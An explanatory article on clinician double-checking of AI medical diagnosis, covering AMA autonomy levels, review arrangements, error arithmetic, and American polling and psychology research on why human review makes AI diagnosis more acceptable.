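# Human double-checking of AI medical diagnosis: public support, regulation and evidence

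## What it means for a human to double-check an AI diagnosis

An AI diagnosis is software output that names, rules out or ranks the conditions a patient may have, based on an image, a medical record or a conversation with the patient. Usually a clinician then reviews the output and decides what to do about it. Many Americans who would turn down a diagnosis from software alone say they would accept one that a clinician had checked, and regulators in the United States and the European Union also rely on this check.

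### What the software does

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), it had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Not all of these devices diagnose, and a device's listing does not show that it improves patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed the devices cleared up to December 2025 and found only three that their makers or users had evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

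Image reading is the most common use. In its simplest form the software highlights abnormal areas on a scan for a radiologist to look at, which is how *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a paper on paying for such tools, illustrates the least involved kind of AI. Newer products go further. In November 2026 the company behind *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced that status for software that drafts the radiology report itself. (The designation speeds up the FDA's dealings with a device. It is not permission to sell it.)

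A risk-scoring program takes facts from a patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and calculates a number, such as the chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. This is a borderline case of diagnosis because the number estimates a risk without naming a disease the patient has today. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives a cardiovascular risk score as its example of information that does not push anyone toward a particular action, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

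Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chat program built on the company's Gemini language models, diagnoses by conversation. It asks about symptoms, narrows the possibilities with further questions and ends with a ranked list of possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on patients with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. The study has since appeared in The Lancet, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before they saw the doctor. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's list reviewed each chart to determine the final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, was on AMIE's list in 88 of 98 cases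 (90%) and at the top in 55 (56%). The comparison is limited, though, because no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases.

Simulated cases allow harder tests. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which works through a case step by step as a doctor would, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of a set of complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. A hospital study is still to come, but a clinician who double-checks a system like this may be less accurate than the system on the same cases, which makes the purpose of the check less obvious.

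### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a diagnostic test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears.

Suppose a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease. It flags 45 of the 50 sick people and misses 5. It clears 855 of the 950 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 95. Only about a third of the 140 people it flags are ill.

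A doctor who reviews only the 140 flagged cases can correct false alarms, but she cannot find the five patients the program missed. They are among the 860 people it cleared, one sick person for every 171 healthy ones, and someone would have to review all 860 cases to find them.

### Review, the loop and autonomy

Human review, or double-checking, means that a clinician examines the AI's output and can change it before it affects the patient's care. This excludes an engineer's monthly audit of the software's error rate, which does not check individual diagnoses, and a review by a doctor who first sees the output after treatment has begun.

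"Human in the loop" is a looser term than "review". It means that the AI's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it, and the act may be no more than a click. Writers often treat the two as the same. *AIDCare*, a paper about software for diabetes care, describes the clinician in the loop as someone who reviews outputs, corrects inappropriate responses and adds clinical context, which is review. The distinction matters because a hospital can guarantee the click by buying software that releases no report without one, but it has no comparable way to guarantee that anyone looked at the output.

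Autonomous AI is a system whose diagnostic output takes effect without a clinician interpreting the case. The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the word more broadly. It maintains CPT, the set of codes with which American doctors report and bill for their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI software into three classes. Assistive software supplies data and leaves the interpretation to the physician. Augmentative software derives a new measure, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches an interpretation of its own, and this class has three levels:

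- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must use her judgment to implement or reject it.
- At Level II the physician gets a reasonable opportunity, such as an alert, to stop the action before it happens.
- At Level III the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician steps in.

If the doctor does nothing, a Level I recommendation is not carried out, whereas a Level II or III recommendation is. Level I software therefore has a human in the loop, even though the AMA calls it autonomous. If the physician interprets the case before accepting the recommendation, the software is not autonomous in the stricter sense.

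The AMA revised this scheme in May 2026, partly because physicians wanted more guidance on when they had to interpret the output and when it could stand on its own, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the original scheme, said in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician". At Level III that judgment is fairly general, since the physician monitors whether the treatment is reaching its goals over many interventions and does not approve each decision.

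*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, warns that a single label can hide important details and recommends reporting separately who approves, who can override and who remains accountable. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise lists the authority to decide separately from the kind of oversight. For diagnosis, it helps to describe who sees what and when.

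### Five arrangements

The clinician may decide first and see the AI's output afterwards. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram, records her opinion, and only then sees the software's marks on the image. She can revise her opinion or ignore the marks. This is closer to software checking a doctor than a doctor checking software, but it still meets the definition of human review because the software's output reaches the patient only through her. It saves no labor, since a clinician still does a full reading of every case.

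More often the clinician sees the AI's answer before deciding. In the Boston study, the doctor received the AMIE transcript, with its list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment. A cardiologist who gets a heart CT with the plaque already measured is in a similar position. She remains responsible for the diagnosis, but she starts from the AI's answer. People tend to follow such advice even when other evidence in front of them shows it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

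In a third arrangement, the AI sorts the cases and humans read only some of them, so no human reviews the cases the AI clears. This is easy to confuse with software that only reorders the queue, where a radiologist still reads every scan, starting with the most urgent. In the screening example above, 140 people would get human review and 860 would get autonomous AI within the same program.

A clinician may also sign off the AI's work after the AI has interviewed the patient but before the patient hears a diagnosis. If the patient had already acted on the diagnosis, the sign-off would be an audit. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE built for this purpose. The program interviews the patient but must not offer any diagnosis or personal advice, and a second program screens each message for advice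 before it goes out. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviews the transcript, note and draft side by side. She can edit the note and the draft, and she must either authorize the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. In a test with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, the physicians needed about 40% less time than physicians had needed for full text consultations in an earlier study.

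Finally, the AI may make the diagnosis without any clinician interpreting the case. The standard example is an FDA-authorized test that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. A doctor may well treat the patient afterwards, but she takes the result as given, much as she would a blood count from the laboratory.

### Hard cases

A doctor who approves forty AI-drafted reports in ten minutes has about fifteen seconds for each. She is in the loop for every report, but whether she has reviewed the diagnosis depends on what she did in that time. Fifteen seconds is enough to read a short draft and notice that it describes the wrong knee, but not nearly enough to go through a CT scan of several hundred images. She probably approved most of the forty without reviewing them, and her signature doesn't show which ones she reviewed.

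A milder case occurred in the Boston clinic, where doctors reported in 16 of 60 surveys about their visits (27%) that they had no chance to review the AMIE transcript or summary beforehand. Officially, all of these doctors had the AI's answer before deciding. This need not have caused harm, because the doctor still saw the patient and made her own diagnosis, but AMIE had already shown the patient its list. A different physician supervised each chat live, could stop it, and spoke to the patient straight afterwards to correct any errors. These supervisors never stopped a chat, but they made remarks to the patient three times, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. The supervisor fits the definition of a reviewer better than a treating doctor who never opened the transcript.

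It is less clear whether a reviewer who cannot see the image is double-checking the diagnosis. She reads the report and can change it, so she technically meets the definition. She can catch a contradiction, or a finding that makes no sense at the patient's age. She cannot catch a tumor that the software overlooked, because the report would read just like one on a healthy lung. "Examines" has to mean comparing the output with the evidence behind it if the word is to mean anything, and by that standard she has checked only the report. Vedadi and colleagues put the full transcript next to the AI's note for this reason, but even a full transcript contains only the answers to questions that the program asked. In their test, the program covered about 64% of the warning signs that examiners thought important, more than either comparison group of clinicians. To cover the rest, a reviewer would have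 had to notice the missing questions and go back to the patient.

Human review requires the power to change the AI's output. A nurse who can record her disagreement with an AI's urgency score but cannot change the score is therefore not providing human review. If her comment goes to a physician who must address it before anything happens, the physician is the reviewer. With AMA Level II software, a physician can stop the action, and if she studies the case in time, she has reviewed it. But there is no human in the loop, because the action goes ahead even if she is too busy to look.

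Some products leave it to patients to get the output checked, by advising them to talk to their doctor. No review takes place until a doctor sees the output. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper, which is neither guidance nor binding, takes a similar view that an instruction is still an instruction when it comes with this advice. Under the paper, software that addresses patients may also count as riskier because patients cannot check what it tells them.

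### The argument for double-checking

The case for relying on human review runs in four steps:

1. People accept AI diagnosis if a human checks it.
2. Law can require that check, or presuppose it.
3. The check removes more errors than it adds.
4. So the check justifies the acceptance.

Surveys provide evidence on the claim about acceptance. The claim about law has two parts because a statute can require a clinician to check the AI's diagnosis, or can leave the software unregulated on the assumption that a clinician will check it.

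Whether a human check reduces errors depends on two rates. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrong-override rate is the share of its right outputs that she changes to a wrong answer. The screening program above was wrong about 100 people and right about 900. With a catch rate of 50%, the reviewer removes 50 errors. If her wrong-override rate is 5%, she adds 45, so the check removes five errors overall. At 6% she adds 54, and the patients as a group would have had more correct diagnoses without her. The more accurate the AI, the fewer right answers she can change before she adds more errors than she removes. Counting errors this way also treats them all alike, so a reviewer who corrected 50 false alarms but found none of the five missed patients would still be credited with removing 50 errors.

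*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* presents two views of human double-checking. The conventional view is that physicians should validate AI output before anyone bases a clinical decision on it. Critics reply that physicians often reject correct suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it, so a human reviewer mostly adds errors when the AI is more accurate.

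The conclusion follows only if the check people have in mind when they say yes is the check they would get. Someone who agrees to an AI diagnosis "if a doctor checks it" probably pictures a doctor studying her scan. She may get that, or the doctor may spend fifteen seconds on the scan and sign off, or she may be among the 860 whose scans nobody looked at.

A rival justification for the check is that it keeps a person answerable for the diagnosis, even if she catches very few errors. Vedadi and colleagues rely on this justification when they write that the overseeing physician "retains accountability" for the decision, and they note that the rules of medical practice require a licensed professional to stay responsible for such decisions at all times. By this standard, even the forty hurried approvals might serve their purpose, provided that the doctor really would have to answer for each of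 them. The patient would then have someone to hold responsible after a mistake, but she might be no less likely to suffer one.

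## How many Americans accept AI diagnosis with and without human review

The argument for double-checking starts from the claim that people accept AI diagnosis if a human checks it. The share of Americans who do depends a good deal on the question asked. In national polls published in 2026, from about a quarter to a little over half answered favorably about AI in their care, but several of the questions did not mention human review.

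### Support, comfort, trust and expected benefit

Conditional support means accepting AI diagnosis only if a human reviews it. To measure it accurately, a pollster has to find out whether the same person would accept the diagnosis with review and refuse it without. Someone who would accept it either way supports AI diagnosis, but not conditionally.

Most polls measure something close to acceptance of AI diagnosis, such as comfort, trust or expected benefit. Comfort is how a person expects to feel when their doctor uses AI, trust is how far they believe the software's results, and expected benefit is what they think AI will do for patients in general. A person's answers on these can differ. Someone may think that AI will save lives overall and still hate the idea of it reading their own biopsy. Someone who doesn't trust a program's reading of their scan may accept the result once a radiologist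 has agreed with it, because they can now rely on the radiologist's judgment.

Polls that ask about trust in AI can produce very low numbers. The nonprofit West Health, which polls with Gallup, found that only 4% of recent users strongly trust the health information they get from AI. About one in ten people who had used it for health in the previous 30 days said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a poll of 1,000 adults in May 2026, found that most would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines or deal with their worries about a medication. We can't infer from either result how many people would accept a diagnosis that a clinician had reviewed, because the review is meant for people who don't trust the software.

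### The Pew survey of June 2026

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, collected the most detailed evidence in a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) published the main results on October 29 in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*.

Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel that it recruits by mail from a random sample of home addresses. According to Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini's *Methodology* (2026), 86% of the panelists invited to this survey took part. The response rate falls to 3% after counting people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting corrects for some of that loss. The margin of error, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, covers only random sampling error and not the effect of question wording, which is much larger.

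Pew asked about eight healthcare tasks. For each, people could say that AI could do it entirely on its own, that AI could do it if a human made a final review, that AI should have no part in it, or that they were not sure. This format is close to ideal for measuring conditional support, because people who pick AI with human review have chosen it over both AI alone and no AI.

Translation for patients was among the most popular tasks for AI. In total, 78% accepted some AI role in it, 52% with a final human review and 26% without one, while 12% wanted no AI. Support was much lower for decisions on insurance claims, where 46% wanted no AI and only 5% would let it decide alone. Support for analyzing and explaining scans and laboratory results fell in between, with about half or more open to AI if a human reviewed the work.

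Accounts of the survey disagree on whether Americans accept AI diagnosis. On the report's web page, Pew writes that Americans are open to AI for tasks that "range from scheduling to diagnoses", though they generally want human review. Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, wrote that respondents were not comfortable with AI diagnosing conditions even with a human in the loop. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* also reported that people would not accept AI that drives diagnoses.

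The text of Pew's report is more cautious than its summary. Pew writes that openness "drops off" when AI would directly drive diagnoses or insurance decisions, and that views of AI making diagnoses on its own are about as "tepid" as views of AI deciding insurance claims on its own. The competing accounts could still describe the same survey answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% accepted AI diagnosis with human review, 5% accepted it without review and 35% wanted no AI. Half the public would then be open to AI diagnosis in some form, but less than half would have chosen the reviewed kind. Heath's version goes further and may draw partly on a separate Pew question about comfort, which did not mention review. In any case, Pew's description does not suggest that a large majority accepts reviewed diagnosis.

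That separate question was how people would feel if their own doctor used AI "for things like diagnoses and treatments". Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable and 10% were not sure. The breakdown below comes from Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026) to the report.

| Group | Comfortable (%) | Uncomfortable (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
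| All adults | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Men | 36 | 54 | 10 |
| Women | 24 | 65 | 10 |
| Ages 18–29 | 23 | 68 | 9 |
| Ages 30–49 | 29 | 60 | 11 |
| Ages 50–64 | 34 | 55 | 10 |
| Ages 65 and over | 34 | 57 | 9 |
| White | 31 | 59 | 9 |
| Hispanic | 24 | 64 | 11 |
| Black | 30 | 57 | 13 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 39 | 54 | 7 |
| College graduates | 34 | 59 | 7 |
| Postgraduates | 41 | 53 | 6 |

No group in the table had more people who were comfortable than uncomfortable. Comfort differed most by income, at 43% among higher-income adults and 22% among lower-income adults, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a local news report on the survey. Perhaps surprisingly, adults under 30 were the least comfortable age group.

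Answers to the three-way question divided along some of the same lines. On all eight tasks, people with the most education and income were more open to AI, reviewed or not, than people with the least. For prescription refills, 86% of people with the highest incomes were open to AI, compared with 59% of those with the lowest. Asian adults were more open than other groups on several tasks, including diagnosis. On insurance claims, 65% of Asian adults would allow AI some role, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults.

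Pew also asked what using AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment would do to patients' health. The public split almost evenly, with 37% saying it would improve health, 36% saying it would worsen it and 26% expecting little difference. Fewer people (30%) would be comfortable with their own doctor using AI, so at least some of those who expect a benefit would not be comfortable with its use in their own care. Higher-income adults were more likely to expect better health than worse (55% to 26%), while fewer lower-income adults expected better health than worse (25% to 41%).

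People were more pessimistic about AI's effects beyond diagnosis. Forty-seven percent thought AI would harm the relationship between patients and providers, and 10% thought it would help. Fifty-one percent thought it would harm the privacy of health information, and 8% thought it would help. Access to care was the exception, with 31% expecting it to improve and 20% expecting it to decline.

### The Gallup survey of November 2026

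Gallup's question about comfort with AI included human review. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports that more than half of American adults would be comfortable letting AI decide on diagnoses and treatments if a clinician "can review and override" its decisions. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, also describes this comfort as conditional on human oversight.

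The survey also covered what clinicians believe about their patients. Only 36% of primary care clinicians think that their patients are comfortable with decisions driven by AI, according to Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, who puts the gap between patients and clinicians at 20 percentage points. That implies a figure of about 56% for patients. (Yesil's title says "trust", but the question was about comfort.)

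Yesil concludes that clinicians severely underestimate how comfortable patients are with AI-driven decisions. This holds only if both groups had the same arrangement in mind, and Yesil's description of the clinicians' answer doesn't mention the power to override the AI. A doctor who guesses that 36% of patients are comfortable is close to Pew's 30%, which came from a question that didn't mention human review. She may be roughly right about how patients feel about AI alone and wrong only about how much her own involvement would reassure them.

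Gallup's question also sets a weaker condition than Pew's middle answer. Gallup's phrase "can review and override" requires only that a clinician have the power to step in, even if she never opens the case, while Pew's answer requires a human to do a final review. A hospital that let doctors override the AI but gave them no time to do so would meet only Gallup's condition. But respondents probably understood the two phrases in much the same way.

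Most of the providers who would review AI diagnoses have not had much preparation for it. Yesil reports that 89% of providers had used AI in the past year, for tasks such as checking medications and gathering symptoms, while 20% had received formal training in these tools.

### Polls that only imply a check, or leave it out

Some surveys describe AI as the doctor's helper and leave respondents to infer that the doctor decides. Healthcare Finance News' *Patient engagement around AI is mixed* describes an Ipsos poll from 2024 or earlier in which 87% were fine with AI doing clerical work and 50% were comfortable with it assisting physicians, but only 14% wanted it to make a diagnosis on its own. The drop from 50% to 14% is an imperfect measure of how much people value the doctor's presence, because the AI's job changes too, and "assisting" could mean looking up drug interactions.

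A survey for the insurer UnitedHealthcare from about the same time focused more closely on diagnosis. HealthExec's *Almost half of healthcare consumers ready to embrace medical AI* reports that 46% of respondents were open to their physicians using AI to help make diagnoses and 28% were not interested. The most common reason for being open to it was better accuracy, given by 46% of that group. Of those not interested, 47% preferred the expertise of a trained professional. Since the question was about physicians using AI, this suggests that some people thought it meant AI replacing their doctor.

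*Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford-led survey that included a neutral answer. About a quarter of respondents were comfortable with their providers using AI and nearly a third were neutral, leaving a little over 40% uncomfortable. Pew offered "not sure" but no neutral answer, and 60% said they were uncomfortable. The comfortable share was similar in both surveys, so a good part of Pew's uncomfortable majority may be people with mild or unsettled views who would have chosen a neutral answer.

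In the same survey, 44% of respondents were neutral about physicians using AI to generate second opinions. College graduates were more likely to favor the idea (46.3%) than people without a high school diploma (14.6%). Among respondents who had already used AI for their health, 36.6% trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal" to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of those who had not. Handler and colleagues caution that this does not show that use creates trust, because people who trust AI are more likely to try it. They found no statistically significant differences by political affiliation, insurance status or overall health.

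Powers Health's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports that 42% of the 1,007 people polled by Ohio State University's medical center in 2026 were open to AI in their care. When the center asked the same broad question in 2024, 52% were. AI "in care" can mean anything from appointment reminders to cancer diagnosis, so the poll is weak evidence of how many people accept AI diagnosis with human review.

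Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) also reports that 62% use AI to help understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, and 44% to help explain test results or a diagnosis. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the lower figures from other surveys. Verasight found that 27% had used AI in the past three months to understand a condition, symptom or diagnosis, and about a third of Handler and colleagues' respondents had ever used AI for healthcare. The 62% may be a share of AI users only. Even by the lower figures, tens of millions of adults consult AI about their symptoms with no clinician involved, while most Americans say they are uneasy about doctors using AI.

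The Sacred Heart University (2025) poll covered more topics, including awareness of AI in healthcare, willingness to use AI-powered services and views on patients' rights. TechTarget, in an article that appears to describe this poll, reports that 64.5% knew healthcare used AI and 57% thought it could improve access to health information and services. These figures measure awareness and expected benefit, not acceptance of AI diagnosis.

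An older survey, covered by Healio (2023), gives some idea of how many adults would accept AI without a clinician. In it, 32% were comfortable with a primary care visit led by AI. Respondents had to imagine a medically trained AI because no such product was on the market.

The table sets the questions side by side. It paraphrases the wording.

| Source | What people answered about | Clinician's check in the question? | Result |
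|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya, on Gallup | AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions | Yes: a clinician can review and override | Over half comfortable (about 56%) |
| Yam and colleagues, for Pew | AI analyzing and explaining scans and lab results | Yes: final human review is one of three answers | About half or more open with review |
| Yam and colleagues, for Pew | Own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | No, though a doctor is the user | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable |
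| Healthcare Finance News, on Ipsos | AI assisting physicians | Implied | 50% comfortable |
| Healthcare Finance News, on Ipsos | AI making a diagnosis on its own | No: the question rules it out | 14% want it |
| HealthExec, on UnitedHealthcare | Own physicians using AI to help make diagnoses | Implied | 46% open, 28% not interested |
| Handler and colleagues | Providers using AI | No, though a provider is the user | About a quarter comfortable, nearly a third neutral |
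| Powers Health, on Ohio State | AI in one's own care | No | 42% open |
| Healio | A primary care visit led by AI | No | 32% comfortable |

None of these polls found a large majority in favor of AI diagnosis. Gallup found a modest majority with the question that states the clinician's power most plainly. Pew's result for scans and lab tests is around half or somewhat above, Ipsos's figure for assisting physicians is exactly half, and the UnitedHealthcare figure is just under half. Support is below half on every question that leaves out human review. The large majorities in these polls are for other uses, such as clerical work (87%) and translation (78%). It is fair to say that human review wins many people over and that roughly half of Americans accept AI diagnosis when it is in place, but saying that most do somewhat overstates the results.

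### Whether acceptance is rising or falling

Vaidya writes that patients are getting more comfortable with AI making clinical decisions, but Ohio State's figure fell ten points in two years.

Pew's earlier survey of 11,004 adults found 60% uncomfortable and 39% comfortable, according to IT-Online. In 2026 the uncomfortable share was the same, but the comfortable share had fallen to 30% and another 10% were "not sure". The earlier answers add up to 99%, which leaves no room for a "not sure" group of that size. The likeliest explanation is that Pew added that answer and that hesitant people who would earlier have said "comfortable" chose it. If so, the nine-point drop is weak evidence that people changed their minds, and it gives Ohio State's result little support.

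Changes within groups are easier to believe. Among adults under 30, the share who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. That share also rose by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 among Black adults. Over the same years, the share of adults 65 and over who expect an improvement rose by 8 points, to 42%. These changes partly cancel out, so the national figure has barely changed.

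### Open to it and uncomfortable with it

At least one adult in ten accepts AI analysis of test results with human review but is uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment. This follows from Pew's survey, in which about half or more accepted reviewed AI analysis of scans and lab results, but only 40% were either comfortable with their own doctor using AI or unsure. If Gallup's sample represents the same public, comparing its 56% with Pew's 40% gives an overlap of at least 16% for diagnosis. The true overlap could be much larger.

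People can reasonably be open to AI diagnosis without feeling comfortable with it, just as they agree to colonoscopies though few would say they are comfortable with one. Being open to it means being willing to permit it, and patients may do so because they think it is useful or because they expect it to happen anyway.

The questions also lead respondents to imagine different situations. When Pew offers a final human review, it supplies a reassuring detail. When it asks how they would feel if their doctor used AI for diagnoses and treatments, they have to fill in the details themselves, and may picture a doctor reading the answer off a screen. The three-way question also draws people with no firm opinion to its middle answer, and the neutral responses in Handler and colleagues' study suggest that there are many such people.

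Patients may also doubt the reviewer. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Medical Economics (2026), 90% of respondents expressed confidence in their doctors, who were the most trusted source of health information. But when Pew asked about doctors' handling of AI, 26% had high confidence, 34% had some and 25% had little or none. The surveys used different scales, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Still, a doctor's check can offer only limited reassurance to the quarter of the public with little or no confidence in how doctors handle AI. Polls like these cannot show which explanation matters most, which would take experiments that vary only the human check.

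### Being told, and having a say

The public is far less divided on disclosure. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, published in August 2026, drew on the same June survey. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them when AI is used in their healthcare, according to Healthcare Dive.

Pew also asked 1,737 of the respondents, about half the sample, whether a provider or their office "should tell you" if AI was doing particular tasks. For making a diagnosis, 81% said yes, 10% said no and 9% were not sure (Pew Research Center, 2026). Fewer said yes for taking notes during an appointment (72%) or scheduling one (56%).

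Discomfort with AI does not fully explain why people want to be told when it is used in their diagnosis. Pew Research Center's *White adults are more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to say* reports that 86% of White adults want to be told, compared with 83% of Asian adults, 72% of Hispanic adults and 64% of Black adults. White and Black adults differ by 22 points on this question, though they are almost equally comfortable with their doctors using AI, at 31% and 30%. Asian adults are the most comfortable group and the second most likely to want to be told. Evidently, many people who don't object to AI still want to know when it is used.

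*53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that 53% think they have "not too much" or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare. Many would like more control, according to the title of Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used*. Nearly half were not sure whether a provider had already used AI in their care. For these patients, accepting AI diagnosis only if a human checks it is largely hypothetical, because patients who don't know that software produced their diagnosis have no reason to ask whether anyone reviewed it.

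## Why a human check makes AI diagnosis more acceptable

Polls suggest that people accept AI diagnosis more readily when the question mentions a clinician's review, but the polls don't show why. The obvious explanation is that people expect the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers have also proposed reasons that have little to do with mistakes. People may think software overlooks what is unique about them, or feel that they understand a doctor's reasoning better than a program's. They may want someone who can change the diagnosis or be held responsible for it, or they may simply value having a doctor. If a review catches few errors, patients who wanted it for that purpose should lose interest, but those who want their own doctor involved might still value it.

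### The worry about being an average case

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people avoid medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", the worry that it cannot account for their unique characteristics and circumstances. In one of their experiments, participants could sign up for a free stress diagnosis. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports that 40% enrolled when the offer named a human clinician and 26% when it named a computer, although the accuracy information was the same.

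Longoni and colleagues tested the explanation in later experiments in the series. They found that people who saw themselves as more unique resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalized or asked about care for someone else. It also disappeared when the AI supported a human provider who, in the wording HealthExec quotes, "remains in charge of making the critical medical decision".

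That last condition is the closest the series comes to human review, but in it the doctor makes the diagnosis with the AI's help. We therefore can't infer from the result whether people would accept a diagnosis that the AI had made and a doctor had signed off. Bonezzi nevertheless concluded that companies should enlist physicians to "verify and endorse" what the AI recommends, according to his business school, NYU Stern.

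A larger experiment complicates the idea of uniqueness neglect. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 American adults in early 2021 to imagine that they might have leukemia or sleep apnea and to choose between a human specialist and an AI clinic. The clinic was chosen by 47%. Some participants read that the AI would use 36 measurements to draw up a plan just for them, which made no significant difference. Others read that a trained counselor at the clinic would interview them for 45 minutes about their lifestyle and values, which raised the odds of choosing the AI by 27%. If people mainly feared that software ignores what is different about them, the 36 measurements should have helped too, so perhaps they wanted a person to listen to them.

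### Feeling that one understands the doctor

Patients often call AI a black box because they cannot see how it reaches its answers. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, reported in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that people also overestimate how well they understand the way doctors make decisions. A patient may wrongly feel that she could explain how a dermatologist recognizes a melanoma, and so prefer the dermatologist to the AI. Brief interventions that improved people's sense of understanding the AI made them more willing to use it, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Understanding resistance to medical AI* (2021).

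On this account, a human check makes AI diagnosis more acceptable because patients think they can follow the last step before treatment, even if the doctor catches no errors. This is an inference, because the main comparison was between human and algorithmic providers, not between reviewed and unreviewed AI.

Evidence on how much people care about explanations is mixed. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey of dermatology patients who gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). About 42% of them would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decision. In a British study, members of the public had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, and 86% to 92% chose accuracy for healthcare.

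### The power to change the answer

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast high school students' scores on a mathematics test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told participants that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and let them choose between its forecasts and their own. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to use its forecasts unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

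The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to whether people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 participants, 47% chose it when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. Participants also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average.

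If patients feel the same way about a doctor's power to override an AI, it would reassure them even if the doctor could change very little. Gallup's modest majority, for instance, were told only that a clinician could step in. The comparison is only suggestive, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were forecasting test scores and made the adjustments themselves, whereas a patient whose doctor can override the AI still has no control of her own.

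### Someone answerable, and someone familiar

The evidence that people want someone to be accountable for a diagnosis comes mostly from discussions with patients. In workshops for *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, several participants said that human oversight added reassurance and accountability and made them trust AI more. Such remarks don't show whether patients value accountability itself or the catching of errors, because a doctor who is accountable for mistakes also has a reason to look for them. An experiment to separate the two would have to keep the doctor's checking the same and vary only whether she took responsibility.

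Interviews also suggest that patients value the relationship itself. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* reports interviews with ten Danish patients who trusted their general practitioners and accepted AI in the practice as long as the doctor kept the central role. Ten people are too few to show how common this view is. Robertson and colleagues' experiment may be better evidence, because the counselor's presence made the AI clinic more attractive even though she had no part in the diagnosis and could not have corrected it.

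### When a doctor's involvement does not help

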